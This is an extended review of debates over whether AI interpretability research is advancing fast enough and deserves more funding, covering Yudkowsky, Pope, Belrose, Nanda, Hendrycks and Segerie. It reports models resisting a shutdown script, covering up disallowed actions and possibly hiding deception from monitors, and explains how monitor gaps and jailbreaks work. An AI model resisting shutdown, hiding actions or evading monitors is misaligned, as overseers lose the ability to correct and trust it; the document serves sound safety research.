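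Yudkowsky's favourite interpretability success illustrates how far the field still has to go. In late 2024, chatbots commonly claimed that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce had recorded which passages most strongly activated each neuron in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When the small model got the question wrong, they looked up its most active neurons. Some were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. The researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, and the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work highly because he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought, but he also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

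In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later acknowledged that it wasn't true. But as far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody from the firm has corrected the claim with either government. An official who still believes it has no reason to pay for interpretability research.

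Yudkowsky and Soares say that about a decade ago they told a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could work out how, and that they would still advocate this today. Their reasons are mostly practical. They thought that proven researchers would move into the field if someone paid them, and that a foundation could tell good interpretability work from bad more easily than it could judge MIRI's own research. The foundation also wouldn't have to take a risk on eccentrics, which they believe foundations find almost impossible to do.

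A billion dollars is roughly 8 to 15 times the annual staff cost estimated earlier, but it is small compared with the progress they say is needed. If the field had spent $500 million so far and progress were proportional to spending, becoming 50 times as advanced would take $25 billion in total, and becoming 5,000 times as advanced would take $2.5 trillion. So they can't be recommending the billion because they expect it to be enough.

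Yudkowsky was blunter about the limits of money in the 2023 *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*. He said that AI companies could spend perhaps ten times as much on alignment (the transcriber was unsure of the number) and still not reach 10 per cent of what they needed, because they didn't know how to turn resources into the information they lacked. He was talking about alignment in general, though, and in the same session he called the work of Chris Olah, who studies the insides of models, "unabashedly good". He added that publishing it might slightly advance capabilities.

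Yudkowsky worries more about time than about any barrier in principle. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he allows that human science could solve every problem listed, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He expects people to get neither, because a failed attempt with a powerful enough system would be the last. He also doubts that detection would be enough. If a company learns that a model is planning to kill people, it still doesn't know how to build a stronger one that isn't. And if it keeps training until its tools stop flagging a problem, it may only have trained the model to think in ways they can't read, which is the danger behind Amodei's hidden exam.

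### The argument from stakes

A simple calculation can reconcile the optimist with the pessimist, although neither sets it out in these works. Extra spending is worthwhile if

reduction in risk × loss avoided > cost

If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, then lowering its probability by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, is worth $1 billion. A programme that achieves this is justified at any cost up to that amount.

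Suppose an optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks the programme would remove a thousandth of that risk, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. A pessimist puts the chance at 95 per cent and thinks the programme would remove only a ten-thousandth of it, a reduction of 0.0095 points. Although their estimates are very different, each should be willing to pay about $10 billion for the programme.

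The reduction in risk doesn't have to be a single guess. Interpretability prevents a catastrophe only if a developer trains a dangerous model, the other checks miss it, the new tools catch it and the developer then acts on the warning. With probabilities of 5, 20, 1 and 50 per cent, the result is

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00005

or 0.005 percentage points, worth $5 billion. On these numbers a tool would be a bargain even if it caught only one in 100 of the dangerous models that had slipped past everything else. But if any of the four numbers is zero, so is the product, and the last one deserves more attention than it usually gets. If competition prevents every company from holding a model back, as Amodei half suspected, a warning is useless unless someone can also repair the fault.

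With $100 trillion at stake, the same calculation would justify spending a billion dollars on almost any safeguard with a small chance of helping, such as better outside testing or tighter computer security. Suppose a billion dollars spent on interpretability lowers the risk by 0.002 percentage points, and a billion spent on another safeguard lowers it by 0.006. The first is worth $2 billion and the second $6 billion. Both are worth more than they cost, but a funder with only one billion should choose the other safeguard. The stakes are therefore a good argument for spending on safety, but not for favoring interpretability over other safeguards. Nanda, who has spent years in the field, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

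The spending could also do harm. The research might speed up capabilities, or a company might release a model it would otherwise have withheld because a scan found no problems. If a programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.003 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 0.002, the expected reduction is 0.001 points, which again is worth $1 billion. If the odds are reversed, the expected reduction is zero. Nobody can yet estimate the odds well enough to tell these two cases apart.

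The calculation is more useful for deciding who should pay. It counts losses to everyone, but a company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If the company is worth $1 trillion, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000 is worth at most $10 million to them, a hundredth of its value to the world. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little on their own, which is a good reason for governments and foundations to contribute. This also helps explain why Amodei appeals to his rivals' interest in profits, since an explanation that a bank will pay for brings in revenue whether or not it prevents a catastrophe.

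## The case that current progress is adequate

Few researchers say outright that interpretability is advancing fast enough. Christopher Potts of Stanford University comes close in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), calling the pace of technical innovation "incredible" and saying that success stories are mounting quickly. But fast progress may still be inadequate if the field has far to go.

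The people least worried about the state of interpretability usually think developers can make AI systems safe without explaining much of what happens inside them. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made the boldest version of this case in 2023, when they argued that training already gives developers strong control. Neel Nanda makes more modest claims about what partial understanding and models' written reasoning can do.

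### Pope's optimism of 2021

The title of Pope's 2021 post, *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, is a little misleading, because he was optimistic about what researchers could achieve but not satisfied with what they had done. He argues that they could probably build powerful systems much easier to interpret than the ones they had. But he also says that machine learning interpretability lags behind what should be possible, and that the field had put "roughly zero effort" into making leading models interpretable.

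His main argument is a thought experiment. Aliens hand over a collection of AIs, some about as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person. Researchers get a few decades to study them with 1960s technology. They can't pause, copy or rerun the AIs. They can put up to ten electrodes into each one, but each electrode is much bigger than the circuits around it and picks up only an average of their activity. Neuroscientists were working under much the same limits in 1953, when James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward. Robert Heath showed something similar in people ten years later, and the technique has worked in every vertebrate tested so far. Anyone judging by the record of machine learning would have expected researchers with these limits to learn very little.

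Pope suspected that brains might be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size. One reason could be dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. If a single neuron stored the concept "tree" and training switched off 10 per cent of neurons, the network would lose the concept a tenth of the time. Storing it in three neurons would cut that risk to 0.1³, or one in 1,000, but a researcher would have to find all three. Pope also allowed that neuroscientists had put in more work, and that publication bias made their results look better than they were.

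Olds and Milner learned where to apply a current to influence a rat's behavior, but not how the rat works out what it wants. Pope can count this as interpretability because his definition includes being able to change a system's internal states and predictably influence what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know what every number in a network means, so they can conclude from the same neuroscience that the problem is hard.

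Pope proposed measuring progress by this kind of influence. Researchers would find the neurons most responsible for a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, then silence them and record how far the probability of the right answer fell. If it fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the score would be 75 per cent. Developers could then compare network designs by their average scores, or even train networks to score well. Pope warned, though, that a network trained this way might score well without becoming any easier to understand.

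Pope also guessed that larger networks would be easier to interpret because they have room to give each concept its own neurons. The Gemma 3 measurements by inneratom-ai only partly support this guess. The larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total, so researchers have more to examine. His broader prediction, that a neglected field could make a lot of progress, has proved more accurate, judging by the millions of features that researchers have since extracted.

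Pope's 2023 post, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, replies to a podcast interview and hardly discusses interpretability. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could control the goals of a system made of "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers. Pope answered that the ordinary theory of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, already explains how a learner picks up unwanted goals. He didn't argue that people could read the matrices. People like ice cream, for example, because eating it sets off their reward circuits. He concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions.

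In the same post, Pope listed some odd things people can do to neural networks. They can swap neighbouring layers and lose little performance. They can also train a model further on a task, then subtract the old weights from the new ones to get a "task vector". Adding several of these vectors to the original model makes it better at several tasks, and subtracting one makes it worse at the corresponding task. Pope used these examples to argue that machine learning is unlike rocketry, where rearranging the parts causes an explosion. None of these operations requires knowing what any single weight represents, and his next argument depended on that fact.

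### Control without explanation

Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, published the argument in September 2023 in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She and Pope expanded it later that year in the essay *AI is easy to control*. According to Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent.

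Belrose compares shaping a neural network to raising a child. Parents can set an example, reward and punish, but they can't see which neurons are firing in a child's brain or adjust the connections. Most children still turn out reasonably well, though some do the opposite of what their parents tell them. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, so Belrose thinks they have far better tools than parents do.

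The most important of these tools is gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. For each weight, the developer's software calculates how the error would change if the weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A developer can improve a network without knowing what its weights mean. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which multiplies the input, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a step size of 0.01, the weight becomes 2.18, the output 6.54 and the squared error about 6.05. In a large model, the software adjusts billions of weights this way at once.

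Belrose says gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", because it takes into account everything the network computes on the way to its output. If part of a network were working on a secret plan to kill its users, that part would not be improving the network's scores, so she expects training to weaken it. She is also encouraged that human reward systems reliably produce empathy, parental instincts and a desire for revenge despite being simple enough to fit in the genome, and that developers can already use much more sophisticated rewards.

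Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes" because developers have this access. Nate Soares, who had only skimmed their essay, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them, and that interpretability was closing it slowly. Pope replied that the white-box point "has ~nothing to do with mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). He claimed that directly optimising a system's weights controls it better than working on it from outside, even if the developer has no idea how the system works.

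That reply makes clear that Pope thought the control developers already had through training was adequate. He could hold this view while thinking that interpretability was going badly, so the essay is not evidence of good progress in interpretability. If the argument is sound, though, it weakens the case for a much larger budget, because safety would depend less on explanations that nobody has yet.

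### Access to a network and access to a brain

Belrose and Goodfire's Eric Ho are right that an experimenter can measure far more in a neural network than in a brain. Brain scans pick up electrical activity or blood flow over whole regions, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

Repetition may be an even bigger advantage. Nanda told Wiblin that neuroscientists can't rerun a human brain under exactly the same conditions with one small change, whereas this is easy with a network. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. The researcher asks the model which sport Jordan played and saves the activations, then asks the same question about the baseball player Babe Ruth. While the model processes the second question, the researcher replaces the activations in one part of the model with those saved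 from the first. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part probably carries the knowledge. Researchers call this activation patching and can repeat it on one part of the model after another.

Researchers can also return a model to its earlier state after each experiment, so that one trial doesn't affect the next. Byrnes objects that this would be harder with an AI that keeps learning, because it would soon differ from the system researchers had tested. Belrose answers that they could include the learning in the experiment and watch what happens in different environments. This would help, but they would then have to test many possible histories as well as many questions.

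Even with all this access, the experimenter still has to work out what the numbers mean. Byrnes writes that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, it might take decades to give a satisfying explanation of why it doesn't answer "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane reliably pitched to the left in thin air, its designers could probably find the reason fairly quickly. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, thought that researchers might have a rigorous way to answer such questions about language models in under a decade, though nobody in the exchange claimed to have one already.

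An experiment Nanda described to Wiblin shows that researchers can successfully change a model and still misunderstand the change. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked for directions to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that they had altered a piece of knowledge the model used for many purposes. But later work found that if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model also answered "Rome". By Nanda's account, the edit had added a new fact strong enough to drown out everything else, rather than replacing the old one.

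Nanda thinks the same thing happens when developers try to make a model forget dangerous information. They often suppress the knowledge without deleting it, and a person with full control of the model can undo the suppression fairly easily. This counts against the argument from access, because developers can adjust the weights until a model gives the answers they want and still be wrong about what they have done to it.

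Soares accepts that researchers could eventually understand AI systems by interpreting their internals, but he expects them to notice wasted or duplicated work inside a network long before they know how to give it good goals. Developers would use those findings to build more capable systems. To benefit from the safety knowledge, they would have to stop advancing capabilities until researchers found it.

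### What training cannot correct

Gradient descent can only correct faults that affect the score. If a good model and one that has only learned to look good give the same answers in training, as Amodei feared, their scores are equal and give the developer no reason to prefer the good one. The second model goes uncorrected because the training data never exposed the difference, not because it tricked gradient descent.

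Sam Marks, another commenter on Byrnes's post, agreed with Belrose and Pope that developers have many advantages over parents, but he gave a concrete version of this problem. Suppose that throughout training, people press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with an answer. A model could learn to value either making people happy or having the button pressed. Marks thought it wasn't obvious which it would learn, since both goals are simple for a model that knows about the button.

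Belrose had two answers to this kind of worry. First, she argued that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that secret plots are an unnecessary complication. Second, she argued in a comment on her September essay that truly internalising a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations. On this view, researchers don't need to find the goal inside the network, but they do need to know how networks generalise, and she thought they already knew a fair bit about that. Marks was less confident in the theory and didn't regard it as strong evidence against models behaving well in training and then pursuing other goals after release. The theory would have to be very good to settle the matter, because nobody can safely stage some of the new situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to take power.

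Experience since 2023 has weakened the optimistic reading. Recent models have tried to cover up disallowed actions, even though their developers had all the access that Belrose describes. That access didn't give the developers reliable control. The cover-ups don't prove that any model deliberately circumvented gradient descent, since the developers may simply have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Byrnes thought the argument applied only to systems trained much like the language models of 2023. Belrose rejected that limit and said it would hold for almost any AI whose weights developers adjust directly. Under Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt quoted a broader claim from the joint essay, that each generation of controllable AIs could help to control the next, perhaps indefinitely. Greenblatt accepted this if each generation really is aligned with the one before. If developers have only managed to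 stop each generation from doing harm, the process could fail at the first AI whose work is too difficult for people to check. Interpretability would be most valuable at that point, because developers would need some way to tell whether they had aligned the AIs or only stopped them from doing harm.

Pope and Belrose both defended the argument in their replies to Soares and Byrnes at the end of 2023. Those replies came before the incidents of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what either thinks now.

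### Settling for partial understanding

Nanda's more cautious position is that people can do useful safety work with incomplete knowledge of a model. He doesn't claim that interpretability is adequate on its own. He no longer sees a path to understanding AI deeply and reliably in time, and he recommends several imperfect safeguards, each of which may catch what others miss. In Wiblin's summary, identifying 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time, should help people "muddle through".

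Wiblin put the obvious objection to him, which is that deception could be in the 10 per cent that nobody understands. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a monitor covers 90 per cent of a model's concepts and detects a covered concept nine times out of ten. If a deceptive plan involves a covered concept on three occasions, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it every time is one in 1,000. If the plan involves a concept outside the monitor's coverage, the monitor will miss it however often it occurs. The total chance of a miss is

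0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

or about 10 per cent, and watching the model for longer will hardly reduce it. A new model could make things worse if deception looked different inside it from anything researchers had seen before.

Nanda replies that no field of safety should be expected to provide certainty, and that a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would be extremely helpful. That is a good reason to keep using interpretability to flag possible deception, but not to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a model isn't deceptive.

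In his reply to Yudkowsky, Pope gave another reason for accepting imperfect methods. A defence that stops 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer system will soon stop almost none, because the attackers adapt. He argued that there is usually no adversary when developers train an AI to have good values, so a technique that works 99 per cent of the time is close to a full solution. Developers could train several models and have them check each other.

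If three models each had an independent 1 per cent chance of turning out badly, the chance that all three did would be one in a million. But if the cause were a flaw in their shared training data, that chance could still be close to 1 per cent. Research that Pope himself cites makes shared flaws more plausible, because it shows that networks with similar training end up similar enough inside that researchers can join parts of one to parts of another. He also concedes that a bad enough failure would create the missing adversary, the misaligned AI itself.

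Another objection concerns tools that describe activations in ordinary language. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such a tool might report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activation contained no such reasoning. The explanation might still help with some task, but "usefulness is not the same as understanding". Researchers can partly guard against false explanations by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. That takes more work than reading the explanation, and the Eiffel Tower experiment shows that even a successful intervention can have more than one interpretation.

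### Reading the reasoning and testing the behaviour

The other modest position is that researchers can often find out why a model did something by reading its chain of thought and testing its behaviour, without examining its internals. In Nanda's best example, a model working through maths problems interfered with a script that was about to shut it down, even when its instructions said to allow the shutdown. Nanda thought this might be a real sign of danger, and his team set out to explain it.

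He told Wiblin that they began with the simplest method, reading what the model had written. Its reasoning treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems, or raised the possibility that the script was itself a puzzle the user wanted it to solve. The team then tested this explanation by changing the prompt. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, or that another model would take over, the resistance fell to zero. The model also allowed the shutdown when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model. They ended the project there, without using their more elaborate tools.

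This is good evidence that not every alarming result calls for mechanistic interpretability. The researchers drew a hypothesis from the written reasoning, then ran controlled experiments that made the conclusion trustworthy. The method would be less reliable if a model had a reason to conceal its motives and could tell that the altered prompts were part of a test.

Written reasoning can also be misleading without deliberate deception. Nanda described research he took part in, in which models were asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium, and then whether aluminium has a higher atomic number than magnesium. Models sometimes answered yes to both. Each time, they supported the answer with facts chosen to suit it and never mentioned that the order of the question had made a difference.

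Nanda thinks critics who dismiss chains of thought on these grounds are setting too high a standard. He says a chain of thought can be useful for safety without faithfully recording everything the model computes, as long as the model can't do something difficult, such as sabotaging code or escaping, without writing down the relevant steps. This defence is reasonable for tasks that need long reasoning, but weaker for tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The written reasoning of some recent models has also become harder to monitor, and Nanda himself calls the opportunity to monitor it "very fragile".

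Another weakness of behavioural tests is that good behaviour from a weak system may reveal little about a stronger one. Soares compares this to breeding squirrels to reproduce, which they may do very well, but only because they aren't clever enough to invent birth control. Pope rejects such comparisons because evolution could shape only an animal's genes and the learning system they build, while gradient descent acts directly on the weights that store what a network has learned. That is a strong reply to the analogy with evolution, but Soares's point about testing doesn't depend on the analogy. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* is sympathetic to the growing trust in current models, but says that most of this trust comes from the models' lack of capabilities, since they couldn't seize power even if they tried.

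## The case for spending less on reverse engineering

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, shares Pope and Belrose's view that developers can make AI safer without knowing how each part of it works. He still wants researchers to study the inside of models, but at a coarser level than neurons and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the online publication AI Frontiers a few weeks after Amodei called for more investment. They concluded that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it won't succeed.

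### Complex systems and short explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. The atmosphere and the brain are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts and some properties that appear only in the whole. Hendrycks and Hiscott think neural networks are complex systems too, and owe their power to this complexity. They compare a model's decision to a driver's choice between two adjacent parking spaces, which may result from so many faint influences that no short explanation of it would be true. *The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related argument that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its environment, and that only coarse models of the agent have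 a realistic chance of predicting what it will do in new situations.

Potts answers this kind of objection with the same comparison to biology as Goodfire's Eric Ho, and adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers also disagree about what there is to find in a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that AI reasons by steps a person could grasp, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The weather analogy can't settle this. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because temperature and pressure summarise them reliably, and someone would have to show that a language model has anything comparable.

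The essay's more distinctive argument is about compression. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, or about a kilobyte, so even a one-terabyte model would have to shrink a billionfold. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, the task "would have been a solved problem ages ago".

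A longer explanation would lose less, but even a thousandfold compression of one terabyte leaves a gigabyte, or roughly 170 million words. Hendrycks and Hiscott also worry about the detail that compression discards, because much of a model's complexity handles rare cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

### Representation engineering

Their alternative is representation engineering, an approach named and developed in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). Hendrycks was the paper's last author, so he is recommending an approach from his own group. Researchers look for a direction across many neurons that tracks a concept such as honesty, without working out which connections produce it. They can then monitor the concept (representation reading) or change it (representation control). These methods are much like probes and steering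 vectors.

To find a direction for truthfulness, Zou and colleagues show a model a series of statements and ask it to consider how truthful each one is. They save the activations at the last position before the model answers, subtract them between pairs of statements, and calculate the direction along which these differences vary most. They then score new statements along this direction, as they would with a probe. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. Finding the direction requires no labels, though they used a few labelled examples to choose a layer and to decide which end meant "true".

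For control, they can use the direction *v* as a steering vector, or remove it from the activations *R* altogether:

R′ = R − (R · v / ‖v‖²) v

If R is (3, 1) and v is (1, 1), then R · v is 4 and ‖v‖² is 2. Subtracting (4/2)v = 2v from R leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with v is 0.

Control produced one of the paper's most useful safety results. When attackers added automatically generated jailbreaks, a chatbot refused only 16 per cent of harmful requests. After the researchers amplified its internal response to harmfulness, it refused 83 per cent and still followed 92 per cent of harmless instructions, down from 98 per cent.

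The reading results are harder to judge. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 29.9 per cent on it by the standard method, which takes the answer the model gives the highest probability. Reading the truthfulness direction raised the score to between 65.9 and 69.8 per cent. But prompting the model to rate each answer's truthfulness gave 59.2 per cent, so most of the gain was possible without examining the model's internals.

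The objection that supporters of representation engineering raise also applies to their own method. A single direction for honesty is a far shorter summary of a model than a circuit diagram, so if compression loses the rare cases, this method should lose them too. Zou and colleagues report that a small share of their runs did much worse than average because the direction had picked up a superficial feature that the examples happened to share. They also edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and checked that it still placed the Louvre in Paris. The check was sensible, but it wouldn't have caught the flaw in the earlier Eiffel Tower edit, which appeared when someone asked about Barack Obama.

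In 2023 Zou and colleagues still wanted both mechanistic research, which builds up from a network's parts, and representation reading, which works down from the whole. By 2025 Hendrycks thought the track record of mechanistic research no longer justified the attention it got.

### The record of earlier methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that companies and research institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability over about fifteen years, with returns that are "roughly nonexistent". They support this with a list of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Most of the list predates 2024. The exception is Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, which its researchers made a lower priority in 2025. The essay's newsletter edition described this as a retreat from all mechanistic interpretability, but the wording on the AI Frontiers website mentions only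 sparse autoencoders.

**Feature visualisation** produces a picture of what a neuron in an image model responds to. A program starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. Some of the pictures seemed to show recognisable things, such as whiskers. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the pictures that researchers hadn't selected for clarity were often too strange to interpret. Critics also question whether the pictures are reliable, citing papers such as *Don't trust your eyes* (2023).

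**Saliency maps** mark the parts of an input that mattered most to a decision. In the simplest kind, a program calculates how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shades the pixels accordingly. The maps often look convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they reflected what a model had learned. It replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. It also trained networks on images with shuffled labels.

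Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. A simple program that finds edges in a picture, without using any model, produced strikingly similar images. Other methods multiply each pixel's influence by its brightness. A black background has zero brightness, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and the map takes the shape of the object even if the network has learned nothing.

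The plain gradient method and GradCAM passed both tests, so Hendrycks and Hiscott, who apparently have this study in mind, go too far in presenting the finding as a failure of saliency maps in general. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) responded to the failure with a method whose maps lost much of the bird's outline when the weights were scrambled, as they should. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the tests and described tasks on which Guided BackProp did as well as the plain gradient.

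Researchers had tried to interpret neurons in language models by collecting the sentences that activate each neuron most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to events with dates. In novels, it responded most strongly to characters producing documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. The neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

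This is partly because similar sentences sit close together in the model's activation space, and each collection occupied its own region of that space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share.

This was a real failure, but it gives no reason to prefer representation engineering. Representation engineering uses directions, and random directions that mixed many neurons produced the illusion just as often as single neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which would help both approaches. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly did this by using a much more varied collection of text, though it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

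**The Chinchilla study** is the example closest to the reverse engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott oppose. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether methods developed on tiny models would work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The study examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it matches the right answer to its letter. When it had to give the letter, a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about chance, while the large model scored 68 per cent.

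Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 80 blocks of neurons. The researchers calculated how much each of these 5,200 components directly raised the score of the correct letter. Forty-five of them, fewer than 1 per cent, supplied 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. When the researchers used activation patching to copy those 45 components' outputs from one question to another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

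They then tried to explain the most interesting heads, which attended to the letter beside the right answer and copied it. The information a head used to pick out that letter could be compressed into three dimensions with no loss of performance, and the researchers guessed that it represented something like "the Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work just as well when the options are labelled O, E, B and P. With random letters, though, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. Changing the punctuation between the options, or dropping the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the explanation was only partial, but they don't mention that it still held after these changes to the prompt's format.

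They also argue that individual parts reveal little, because models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. But Lieberum and colleagues suspected that when they altered one component, others made up for it. If networks contain such backups, they could rely on circuits and still survive the loss of a layer.

These four cases are a good reason to distrust explanations that merely look right, but they are weaker evidence against reverse engineering. Zou and colleagues themselves treated saliency maps and feature visualisation as separate from mechanistic interpretability, and in most of these cases people studying model internals discovered the fault.

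Potts thinks it is unfair to say the research has had no returns. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method for tracing an image model's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue a repeated pattern, later led to better designs for other kinds of model. Potts also answers an objection based on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods given more computing power beat designs built on human knowledge. Researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found that the original scheme had a limit that more computing power alone would not have fixed, and replaced it with one that helped models handle very long texts.

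These examples show that analysis can improve AI, but they don't settle the argument about reverse engineering. Potts counts even informal, improvised analysis as interpretability, while Hendrycks and Hiscott object to a particular programme. Potts's examples are also mostly gains in capability, which some safety researchers see as a drawback.

### Does explaining one behaviour mean compressing the whole model?

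The compression argument is a strong objection to complete reverse engineering, because no paragraph could hold everything a model knows about sociology, French and plumbing. But explaining why the model chose the letter C doesn't require most of that knowledge.

After selecting the relevant parts of a model, somebody still has to describe what they do in fewer words than it takes to list their numbers. If a behaviour used 1 per cent of a one-terabyte model, the relevant weights would still take up 10 gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues partly managed this by writing out how a correct-letter head works in a few lines of code. So a short explanation of one behaviour is possible in a large model, at least for a simple, rule-like task. They didn't explain how Chinchilla knew which answer was right, and that may be much harder to summarise.

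The study gives more support to the worry about rare cases. The short code treats all labels alike, whereas the model handles A, B, C and D better than random letters. The researchers thought such differences would matter for odd inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. They had to choose between a description faithful to the model and one that was easy to reason about. The code was good enough for a rough account of the circuit, but a detailed account probably required going back to the underlying algebra.

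How much the compression argument matters therefore depends on what the explanation is for. An investigator explaining a single incident can ignore all other inputs, but someone seeking a guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone must account for them. Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts look well founded for that second purpose.

### Segerie's objection to listing every feature

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) takes that kind of guarantee as a main target. Segerie, who teaches AI safety, reviewed 20 ways Neel Nanda had suggested interpretability might reduce risk and rejected most of them. He usually objected that a more direct method would get the same result. For example, he thought that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would probably have done so by prompting the model. He also argued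 that interpretability researchers mostly explain surprises that other people have already found by measuring behaviour.

Segerie is most confident in his case against "enumerative safety", the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Olah's suggestion about enumerating features is a version of this idea. Segerie's main objection is that a feature isn't safe or dangerous in itself. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns might be planning violence, or it might just be good at recognising guns.

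The properties that worry people are also broader than any one feature. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably draws on features for the date, the place and what its users need. Developers would be reluctant to remove those features because the model would become less useful. A model might even behave deceptively when none of its parts is deceptive, because of how the parts interact with each other and with the outside world. For example, an AI that follows the instructions in a book may do something that nobody could have predicted without reading the book.

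If two features that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together, there are about 450 trillion pairs to check among the 30 million features that Anthropic found in one model. Groups of three would add many more combinations.

Segerie also complained that nobody had properly defined a feature, and that superposition would force researchers to search every possible direction. This part of the critique is weaker now, because sparse autoencoders produce long lists of candidate directions automatically. If Cammarata is right about neurons, the search may be easier still. But the main objection would remain even with a perfect list, because someone would still have to work out which combinations were dangerous.

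Segerie takes another difficulty from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that would seize power if it had the chance needn't have a plan to do so now, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. A scan of the model's current computations would then find no plan to seize power.

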